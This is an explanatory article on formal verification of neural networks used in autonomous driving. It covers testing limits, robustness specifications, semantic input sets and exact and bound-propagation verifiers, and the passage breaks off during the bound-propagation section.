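# Formal verification of neural networks in autonomous driving: why it has been hard and what has been certified

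## Driving networks, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. In autonomous driving, neural networks find lanes, cars and pedestrians in sensor data, predict how other road users will move, and, in a growing number of vehicles, choose the car's path. Developers mostly check these networks by testing them in simulation and on the road, which shows only how they behave on the inputs tried. A proof would also cover the untried inputs in the set, but nobody can yet produce one for most networks of realistic size.

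### The driving stack

Since the DARPA Grand Challenge of 2004, a desert race for driverless vehicles, most developers have split the driving task into separately designed or trained modules, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a description of the scene. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

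Neural networks were first used at the sensor end of this chain, because nobody knows how to specify by hand what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. They were then used for prediction. Planning long relied on rules, and *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes the planning module of the modular approach as hand-coded. Control often needs no network, since conventional feedback controllers work well.

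According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), a modular system behaves predictably within its known capabilities because its rules are fixed and engineers know what passes between the modules. But each module passes on only a summary of its input. Suppose perception reports only boxes around cars and people. Until an engineer adds "ball" to the list of objects, the planner gets no information about a ball rolling into the street, so it misses the hint that a child may be running after it.

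An end-to-end driving network avoids these hand-offs by mapping sensor data directly to driving commands or a planned path. The idea is older than modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, through PilotNet, which learned to steer a real car from recordings of human drivers, to UniAD, which trains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning to improve the final plan. The paper also warns that the term is overloaded. Many current "end-to-end" systems keep internal maps and object lists, but they count as end-to-end because developers train the whole system toward the driving result.

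Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, outlines how its networks fit together in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. A second, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a third component that predicts other road users' behavior and generates trajectories. The full-size models are too big to run in the car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate onboard layer then "verifies" each trajectory. This layer checks one proposed path at a time while the car drives, which is very different from formal verification.

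Competitors disagree about whether such a layered design is safer than a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that the industry's growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate. The designs may differ less than this suggests, since Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the vision-language part of Waymo's system close to what Tesla and Wayve describe. A safety argument for any of these designs has to deal with large learned components between the camera and the wheels.

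### What a network computes

PilotNet is small enough to describe in full. The version that Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) built for *Testing Between the Test Cases* takes a 200-by-66-pixel crop of the camera picture, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 39,600 numbers in all. It outputs one number, the steering command. The network has nine layers of units between input and output. Almost every unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

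output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A unit that cuts off negative totals in this way is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and this network has about 107,000 of them. Each unit in the early layers takes its inputs from a small patch of the picture, while each unit in the later layers takes them from the whole previous layer.

During training, a program adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match an expert's steering on recorded examples, so there is no line of code for "stay right of the solid line" that an inspector could read. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the network is an ordinary mathematical function, like a polynomial, so it is possible to prove properties of it.

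Without the ReLUs, the nine layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, whose largest value would be easy to find by hand. Each ReLU adds a kink where the function changes slope. With 107,000 kinks, no one can tell by inspection how far the steering might swing when the picture changes slightly. Newer driving networks also contain operations that curve between the kinks, such as the attention layers of transformers.

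### Why testing leaves a gap

Fog density and the sun's position vary continuously, so even a large test campaign can cover only finitely many of their values. A digital camera can also produce only finitely many images, but there are too many to test them all. With 256 brightness levels for each of 39,600 values, the number of possible images has more than 95,000 digits.

A network can steer acceptably on two pictures and still fail on a blend of them. Ghalan and colleagues found a case of this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a small steering network in clear conditions only, then paired clear and low-sun pictures of the same spots on the road and blended each pair in every proportion. With the full low-sun picture, the average shift in steering was 0.37 times what the car could tolerate before leaving its lane. At a 60% blend, it was 1.87 times the tolerance.

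The case is weaker evidence against testing than it sounds. Ordinary driving tests had already exposed the network's flaws, since the simulated car left its lane on every low-sun lap, and a 60% blend of two pictures may not resemble any real evening. But the case does show that the worst point of a range can lie in the middle, even when neither end shows a problem.

Test driving is a slow way to demonstrate safety because serious crashes are rare. A common estimate, which Ghalan and colleagues repeat, assumes one fatal accident per 662 million km of motorway driving and concludes that showing an improvement at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometers. The estimate comes from a chapter in a 2016 handbook on autonomous driving, which took the accident rate from German federal statistics.

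The test distance of 10 × 662 million km can be reconstructed from the expected number of fatal accidents. Over ten times the human interval between fatal accidents, a fleet no safer than human drivers should have about ten, and a fleet twice as safe should have about five. The first fleet would do that well by luck only roughly 5% of the time. The test distance therefore assumes a vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers, and even that vehicle would pass only about half the time. On German roads as a whole, fatal accidents are more frequent, at one every 210 million km, so the same reasoning gives a shorter test of 2.1 billion km.

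In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for the United States, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ that the vehicle is at least that reliable. Matching the human rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that it was lower would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same hundred cars.

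Those fleets have since grown. Waymo (2026) reports over 270 million fully autonomous miles to the end of June 2026, close to the RAND minimum, though that minimum applies only to a record without a single death. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries and minor crashes, which are far more common, so mileage is now real evidence about those. But this evidence is available only after the cars are on the road, and it applies to the software that drove the miles, which Waymo says it continually retrains.

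Test mileage also doesn't show how a network handles inputs designed to fool it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a network get it wrong. The standard example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. People still see a stop sign, but the targeted classifier reports a speed limit sign. Random testing would almost never find that arrangement of stickers, but an attacker can find it by searching for the changes that most affect the network's output. Some adversarial examples also fool networks with different architectures. Much of the work on verifying networks has tried to prove that small changes of this kind can't cause errors.

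### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and an output property P. The task is to show that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. For the stop sign, f is the classifier, X might be every image that differs from one photograph by at most two brightness levels in any pixel, and P is that "stop sign" gets the highest score. For steering, X might be every blend of a clear picture and a foggy one, and P might be that the steering command stays within half a degree of its value on the clear picture.

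A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a problem by finding either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in X for which P fails. It may also stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Its proofs can be trusted only if it is sound, but it can be useful without being complete, even if it leaves some problems unsettled.

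A toy network with one input shows the difference between testing a property and verifying it. Let f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1), and let X be the numbers from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Tests at x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all pass for the property "the output never exceeds 0.8", but the property is false because f(0.5) = 1.

The output never exceeds 1.5, but a quick verifier may fail to prove this. A verifier that tracks only ranges computes that the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between −1 and 2. The verifier is sound because this range contains the true range of 0 to 1, but it is incomplete because the range is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5.

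A successful verification produces a certificate that a particular network satisfies a particular property on a particular set of inputs. Retraining changes the network, so the certificate no longer applies. As Ghalan and colleagues note, "certified" in the verification literature means that a computed bound stayed under a chosen threshold, not that an authority has approved a vehicle for the road, as it would in everyday use. A certificate can still be one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. A certificate can also be true but uninformative. All of Ghalan and colleagues' networks are certified for clear weather, because the only image in that input set is the clear one, and its deviation from itself is zero.

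### What stands in the way

To verify a network, an engineer must first write down the property it should satisfy. "Drive safely" is not a statement about a network's output, and even "find the lane markings" is hard to specify formally. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, call it unrealistic to specify lane markings formally in terms of pixel color. An engineer can specify that the network should correctly estimate the distance to the lane center, but the true distance is a fact about the road that is not supplied with the image.

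The input set is just as problematic. The set of all images within a small distance of one photograph is convenient to work with, but it doesn't include the same scene at night. Increasing the distance enough to include the night image also brings in countless images that no camera could take, and an engineer can learn nothing about driving at night from a bound over all of them. Ghalan and colleagues consider this, rather than the mathematics, the real limit on formal methods.

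Mitra and colleagues put more emphasis on computation. They write that a network can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. The two views can be reconciled. Ghalan's team deliberately kept to networks of 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, because computing bounds takes more computation as networks grow. At that scale, describing the fog may well be the harder part, but the models that companies train for their cars are much larger.

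Proofs that take less computation produce a range that always contains the true one but can be much wider, as in the toy network. The gap grows with the size of the input set. Ghalan and colleagues found that, among networks with the same number of ReLUs, deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. A safe network can therefore fail to be certified, and its developer cannot tell from the bound alone whether the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose.

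All of this concerns one image at a time, but in a moving car each command changes what the camera records next. A large steering error in a single frame may have little lasting effect, while a small one that stays in the same direction carries the car out of its lane. When Ghalan and colleagues first judged their networks by the worst single frame, they rejected some that drove cleanly. A passenger cares whether the car's sideways distance from the center line stays within some limit d for the entire trip. Mitra and colleagues write this as |cte| ≤ d, where cte is the "cross-track error". Proving it requires accounting for the camera, the controller and the car's motion as well as the network.

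## Which property to prove, and over which inputs

A verifier cannot start without a formula. For the requirement that a network detect every pedestrian, the formula would be

for every image x: Ped(x) ⇒ f(x) = "pedestrian"

where f is the network and Ped(x) is true of exactly those pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write Ped(x). It would have to be true of a child in a raincoat and of a man half hidden by a parked van, but false of a life-size poster at a bus stop.

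*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) calls it "very hard, if not impossible" to specify a task that mimics human perception. Mitra and colleagues count missing specifications among the main obstacles to verification. One reason to expect this gap to last is that if an engineer could write Ped(x) in a form that a computer can evaluate, the car could run that formula instead of the network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise says that if correctness were formalized, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

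That argument doesn't hold for all software. A sorting program's specification is short (the output is in order and contains the same items as the input) and doesn't include a method for sorting. Some networks are also easy to specify. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) mentions ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose inputs are physical quantities such as the distance to another aircraft. An engineer can write "if the other aircraft is far away" as an inequality, but can't do the same for "if there is a pedestrian in the picture".

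### Specifying the vehicle instead

One response is to leave the network unspecified. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what the specification could be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and proposed specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. Seshia and colleagues give an example for automatic emergency braking:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

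G stands for "at all times", so the automated vehicle (AV) must stay more than Δ away from every obstacle whenever it is moving. The formula refers to positions, not pixels. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes formulas in the same style for safe following distances and overtaking, drawn from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

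Proving the braking formula raises the same difficulty. The car keeps its distance only if its network reports the obstacle, so the proof needs a description of the images the camera will record. It also needs assumptions about other drivers, since one of them could violate the formula by cutting in. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concede that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables for a city street at rush hour. Researchers usually handle missing knowledge by modeling more behavior than can really occur, for example by letting pedestrians move at any speed. The proof stays sound, but the verifier reports many crashes that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues can work backward from a braking rule to constraints on the network's inputs, but they use those constraints to decide where to search for counterexamples and don't regard them as a specification of the network.

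A second response is to limit the network's error. Mitra and colleagues require that |s − s_est|² ≤ r, where s is the car's true distance from the lane center, s_est is the network's estimate, and r sets the permitted error. Engineers can measure s in a simulator or on an instrumented test track, but s is not part of the image, so a network verifier can't prove the requirement. Proofs about the moving vehicle therefore assume such a limit, which someone then has to support with data.

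### What local robustness proves

Most research on verifying networks settles for a more modest property. It starts from one photograph x₀ that a person has labeled and requires the network to give the same label to every image nearby:

for every image x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = the label of x₀

This property is called local robustness. The expression ‖x − x₀‖ is a distance between two images, and ε is the largest distance that the certificate covers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that robustness does have a formal specification. The formula does not use Ped(x), because it applies one person's judgment of one image to all images within ε of it. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), local robustness stays well defined where a full specification is impractical or impossible, and research has centered on it. VNN-LIB, the standard file format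 for verification problems, was designed around it.

A certificate of local robustness rules out every attack within ε on that photograph, including attacks nobody has invented yet. This is useful to someone worried about tampering with the digital image or small amounts of sensor noise.

But the car will never record the photograph x₀ again. A picture of the next pedestrian, on a different street, lies outside the old input set and has no label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of a stated size. To apply that percentage to the road, they must assume that the test photographs resemble what the car will see there, as they would with ordinary test accuracy.

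Seshia and colleagues also define a global version, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby images. This can make sense for a steering command, where "similar" may mean within half a degree. If "similar" means "the same label", the property is far too strong. A photograph with a pedestrian can be changed into one of an empty road in steps smaller than ε. Each step must keep the label, so the empty road is also labeled "pedestrian", and so is every other image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses such a constant classifier as its extreme case, because it is useless even though no change to the input can alter its answer.

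Local robustness can also certify wrong answers, in two ways. The first comes from how the property is worded. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) requires the label to match the network's own answer on the original photograph, x₀. A network that misses the pedestrian in x₀ and in every nearby image satisfies this. Likewise, a steering network that always points two degrees too far left passes a test requiring its command to stay within half a degree of its command on the clear picture. Using a human label or a recorded human steering angle as the reference removes this problem at the center of the set.

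The second way can occur even when the human label is correct, because some images in the set may no longer match it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and looked for changes within that limit that would make human labelers see a different digit. An automatic search succeeded on 37% of the images it tried, and altering images by hand succeeded on 88%. The certified network agreed with the human labelers on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones. It disagreed on the others because it kept its original answer, as the certificate guaranteed, when the correct answer had changed.

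A change of 0.4 is very large, and most certificates for photographs cover changes of only a few brightness levels out of 255. But even a set that small can include images in which an object has disappeared. The right size for ε therefore depends on the scene. Suppose a pedestrian at night is four levels brighter than the wall behind. With ε = 2/255, every pixel of the pedestrian can drop by two levels and every pixel of the wall can rise by two, which makes the pedestrian invisible against the wall.

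A better measure of distance would fix this only if it put every image closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the measure, an engineer could keep one labeled example of each class, give any new image the label of the closest example, and always be right. Choosing the distance therefore raises the same problem as writing Ped(x).

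### The dusk photograph

The commonest input set is the pixel ball, in which each pixel may move by at most ε, independently of all the others:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

Suppose the brightest pixel in a daytime photograph has the value 0.80 and dusk dims every pixel by 30%. The brightest pixel falls to 0.56, a change of 0.24, or about 61/255. Darker pixels change less, so a pixel ball with ε = 0.24 around the original contains the dusk picture.

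The ball also contains many images that dusk would not produce. One pixel at 0.80 can fall to 0.56 while its neighbor, also at 0.80, rises to 1.00. If this happens all over the picture, the result is a kind of static that no camera on that road could form. If a pedestrian's coat has the value 0.50 and the hedge behind it 0.30, both can move to 0.40, and the coat disappears into the hedge. A good network should not report a pedestrian in that image. The engineer therefore learns nothing about dusk from a counterexample in this ball. A proof would cover dusk, but it would also show that the network reports pedestrians who are invisible.

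The alternative is to describe the dimming itself:

D(x₀) = { c·x₀ : 0.7 ≤ c ≤ 1 }

This set contains the same dusk picture at c = 0.7, but its only unknown is c, while the pixel ball for a PilotNet picture has 39,600 unknowns. Changing c changes all the pixels together. At c = 0.7 the coat is at 0.35 and the hedge at 0.21, so the pedestrian remains visible at every point in the set.

Mohapatra and colleagues use a slightly more general formula, with one parameter for contrast and one for brightness. The new value of a pixel x is

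min(max((1 + ε_c)·x + ε_b, 0), 1)

and the dusk example is ε_c = −0.3 with ε_b = 0. The minimum and maximum keep the result between black and white. If z is the expression inside them, the clipped value equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so the formula can become an extra layer at the front of the network. The enlarged network takes the brightness and contrast parameters as its input and holds the photograph fixed. An existing verifier can then prove robustness over a small range of parameters in the same way as it would over a small range of pixels. The pixel ball is the special case with one parameter for each pixel value.

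To measure the benefit, the team trained a small network, with four layers of 256 units, on photographs of German traffic signs. They changed each picture's lightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the largest change they could certify, averaged over 200 test images. Converting the lightness change into a pixel ball gave 0.0025. Giving each pixel its own range raised this to 0.005, and the extra layer raised it to 0.134. Also splitting the range into smaller parts and certifying each separately brought it to 0.332. A search for actual failures first succeeded at 0.365 on average, so the certified change could not have been much larger. The network was the same in every measurement, so most of its apparent fragility came from the choice of input set. The certificates are limited, because the tests considered only one randomly chosen wrong sign per image.

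### Rotations, shifts and patches

A rotation also has a single unknown, the angle θ, but it is much harder to handle than dimming. Each pixel of the rotated picture is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. The weight of any one original pixel is zero for most angles and rises and falls within a small range of them. As θ increases, the picture follows a sharply curved path through the space of pixel arrays.

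Many verifiers enclose the network's output between linear functions of its input. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if such a verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it has also certified every blend of those images. This is harmless for dimming, because a blend of two dimmed images is another dimmed image, but it can make rotation impossible to certify. A blend of an upright bar and the same bar turned by 90 degrees is a cross, which may belong to a different class. If it does, no correct network can pass, even one that handles every real rotation. The solution is to split the range of angles into small intervals. Without splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues could certify only 0.041 degrees on average on the traffic signs. With half-degree intervals, each divided into 100 parts for part of the calculation, they reached 31.5 degrees, compared with 33.4 degrees for the first failure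 found by search.

Shifts by whole pixels don't require such techniques, because there are finitely many and a program can try them all. It can also try every way of covering part of the picture with a blank square, as mud on the lens might. A 200-by-66-pixel picture has about 394,000 possible squares, counting every size and position, and a computer can run a small network on all of them, which gives a proof by exhaustion. In the traffic-sign tests, the guarantee held on average only for shifts of about 2.8 pixels and squares about 2.7 pixels wide. Combining shifts with squares multiplies the number of cases, and shifts by fractions of a pixel vary continuously, so a program can't try them all.

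If an attacker makes the sticker, its content is unknown as well as its position. The input set is then every image that matches x₀ outside some square, with any values inside it. A 20-by-20-pixel square has 8,507 possible positions and 1,200 free color values at each. This set describes one sticker of limited size very well, but it also includes images in which the square hides a distant pedestrian. The engineer therefore has to restrict the positions or accept that the property is sometimes false because the pedestrian is hidden.

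Rotating or shifting a flat picture reproduces only some of the effects of moving a camera on a car. A camera that rolls slightly on its mount rotates the picture, and one that turns slightly shifts it. When the car itself moves half a meter to the left, nearby objects move across the picture much more than distant ones, and things that were hidden come into view. Certificates for this kind of motion need a three-dimensional model of the scene. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometric sets for vision-based controllers because pixel balls miss the simple structure of many real changes.

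### Sets learned from pictures

Some image changes are hard to express as a formula over pixels, even when their cause is simple. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests in the CARLA simulator with altered stop signs, glare, fog and low light, and finds that even small changes in the sun's height can strongly affect perception. The sun's height is a single number, but changing it alters shadows, reflections and glare across the image. To model these changes, one can render the scene at several sun positions and blend the frames, or train a network to produce them.

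Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, take the second route. They use a generative model G, a network trained on pairs of original and altered pictures, which takes a photograph and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version of the photograph. Their input set is

S(x₀) = { G(x₀, μ(x₀) + z·σ(x₀)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

where μ and σ are further networks that set the center and scale of the alteration for each photograph. As z varies, the picture might gain or lose fog. The verifier joins G to the classifier and proves that the label stays correct for every z of size up to δ.

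The paper illustrates the idea with a street sign under varying amounts of snow, but the experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. For each kind of change, the team tried to certify 100 correctly classified images, allowing 20 minutes per proof. With fog on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 84 images at δ = 0.1, 64 at δ = 0.2 and 11 at δ = 0.5. With brightness changes, it certified 97, 96 and 86. An image without a certificate may still be safe, since the verifier can run out of time.

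Another of their experiments suggests that testing can't replace certification. Two digit classifiers, trained by different methods, had similar accuracy on generated pictures of slanted digits, at 78.7% and 79.5%. But when the team tried to certify correctly classified images at δ = 0.1, they succeeded for 37.0% with the first network and 73.8% with the second.

A practical drawback is that δ has no physical unit. Because σ depends on the photograph and on the generative model, δ = 0.2 can mean more fog in one photograph than in another. An engineer who needs a guarantee for visibility down to 100 meters can't get it from the certificate.

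### How faithful the image model is

With both dimming sets and learned sets, the certificate covers only the pictures that the formula or the generative model produces, and the car meets other ones. At dusk, street lamps come on, the sky stays brighter than the road, and the camera may lengthen its exposure, so the picture does not darken by a uniform 30%. Even if it did, rounding would put the recorded picture outside the set. The pixel at 0.80 is level 204 out of 255, and 70% of that is 142.8, which the camera has to store as 143. Strictly speaking, the set D(x₀) may not contain any picture that a camera would record at dusk.

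Surrounding the set with a thin pixel ball accounts for small errors of this kind. The input set then contains every c·x₀ plus a change of up to, say, two levels in each pixel. This brings back the 39,600 unknowns, but each varies so little that the coat cannot vanish, because it is still 36 levels brighter than the hedge at c = 0.7.

For learned sets, Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, if training has gone well enough, most real altered pictures lie within some small distance β of a generated one. They acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice. Even if they do, the real pictures may still lie outside the generated set, so a proof over that set alone doesn't cover them. The set would again need a margin, this time of width β.

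If the generative model leaves out street lamps, a margin can't make up for them. Wu and colleagues suggest that when verification fails, a person can inspect the counterexample the verifier returns. If it resembles a real foggy street, the classifier needs work, and if it is unrecognizable, the generative model does. They also note that mismatches between specification and reality are common throughout formal verification and often unavoidable.

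Inspecting counterexamples can reveal pictures that are in the set and shouldn't be, but not pictures that are missing from it. If the model has never produced a street lamp, no counterexample will contain one. The verification may succeed for exactly that reason, and the engineer will then have no counterexample to inspect.

Finding the missing images requires starting from real ones. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of aircraft taxiing that used a generative model inside the control loop and added a recall metric, which measures how well the generated images cover the plausible ones. This metric depends on a finite sample of images, so part of the argument still depends on testing. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also propose that the vehicle check its assumptions while driving. That is feasible for an assumption about overall brightness, but much harder for the assumption that a scene looks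 the way a model of dusk predicts.

Testing an image model still has an advantage over testing the network directly. Retraining the network doesn't change how light fades on a street, so engineers can check a dusk model against real pictures once and reuse it for each new version of the network. Wu and colleagues point out that collecting those pictures is expensive because someone has to photograph the same streets at different times of day.

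## How verifiers compute a proof, and why the cost grows

Once the property and the input set are written down, a verifier still has to compute the proof. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand and already shows why larger ones are difficult:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the largest possible output is 2, which the network produces at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, among other inputs. It is hard to prove because the proof must cover infinitely many inputs at once.

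### One case for each pattern of signs

The signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ determine whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, so fixing the signs removes the ReLUs from the formula for y. If both signs are positive, for example, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁.

Finding the largest value of such a formula, subject to linear limits on the inputs, is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with many variables. An exact verifier could solve one linear program for every combination of signs and take the largest answer. Two ReLUs have four combinations, and n ReLUs have 2ⁿ. PilotNet has 107,000 ReLUs, so its number of combinations has more than 32,000 digits.

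The real number of cases is smaller, because many ReLUs keep the same sign over the input set. Suppose x₁ stays within 0.1 of 0.8 and x₂ stays within 0.1 of 0.1. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Both are always positive, so there is only one case, y = 2x₁. Researchers call a ReLU stable if its sign can't change over the input set and unstable if it can. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

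Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how many unstable ReLUs they have. For example, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. But z also equals ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2, so an engineer could replace the one stable ReLU with two unstable ones without changing any output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relusplitter, a tool that destabilizes stable ReLUs to turn easy test problems into harder ones with the same answer.

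### Why no fast exact method is known

Deciding whether an input set contains a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

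The proof shows that a verifier could solve logic puzzles. In the Boolean satisfiability problem, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

To turn it into a network, give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a. The first clause becomes

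1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up the three clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach 3. It can, for example with b and c at 1 and a and d at 0, so the formula is satisfiable.

This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and network inputs can take any value in between. With all inputs at 0.5, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1, even in a formula that no choice of true and false can satisfy. The construction therefore needs a second output for each input v:

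ReLU(½ − v) + ReLU(v − ½) − ½

The two ReLUs together give the distance between v and ½, so the result is zero only when v is 0 or 1. Requiring the result to be zero for every input makes the two problems equivalent.

In an earlier proof, in *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a different component for this last step. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepted every value from 0 to 1 and replaced it with the one above. They also repaired the other half of the argument, that a computer can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed checking a counterexample by running the network on it, but they didn't rule out counterexamples with too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the signs of the ReLUs as the solution to check, because only a linear program remains once the signs are known.

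The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. Simplifying a driving network's architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will be easy to verify.

However, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network trained to steer is unlikely to encode a logic problem. Many satisfiability problems from industry are also easier to solve than the worst case.

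### Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers

Before 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex could handle networks with 300 ReLUs because it put off assuming whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative for as long as possible.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts from values that may break some of the limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows the two to be inconsistent at first. If the input is 0 and the output is 0.5, the algorithm changes one to match the other and then repairs any limits that this breaks. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After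 Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the other variables were often tight enough to determine the signs of all the remaining ReLU inputs.

Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property concerned the network's score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, an average of roughly 37,000 per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ possible sign combinations for each. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

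Another exact approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, which handles linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange give the encoding for a ReLU with input a and output y:

a = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ U(1 − k), s ≤ Lk, with k either 0 or 1

Here U and L are numbers large enough that a always lies between −L and U. If k = 0, then s must be zero and y = a, so the ReLU passes its input on. If k = 1, then y must be zero and s makes up the difference between a and zero. Each unstable ReLU adds one switch like k, and the solver searches over the switches' settings. In the two-input network, both ReLUs have U = L = 2.

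Even for small networks, this search can take too long. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran a mixed-integer verifier with a one-hour limit on a handwritten-digit classifier with 200 ReLUs, in two hidden layers of 100. When each pixel could change by up to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier left 3.3% of the test images undecided. That share rose to 28.2% at 0.03 and 40.7% at 0.05.

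Even verifiers described as "exact" may not be strictly exact, because most verifiers work with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The problem remains in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, whether a counterexample very close to the limit is valid can depend on how the software that runs the network rounds its sums. Rounding is unlikely to matter when a property holds by a wide margin, for example when the limit on an output is 2.5 and the output never exceeds 2.

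### Intervals and enclosing lines

Bound propagation avoids the cases altogether by computing a range that contains every possible output.

The simplest version, interval propagation, tracks only a range for each unit, as in the earlier one-input example. In the two-input network, the steps are:

- x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie in [−2, 2].
- Each ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies in [0, 2].
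- Adding the two outputs gives y in [0, 4].

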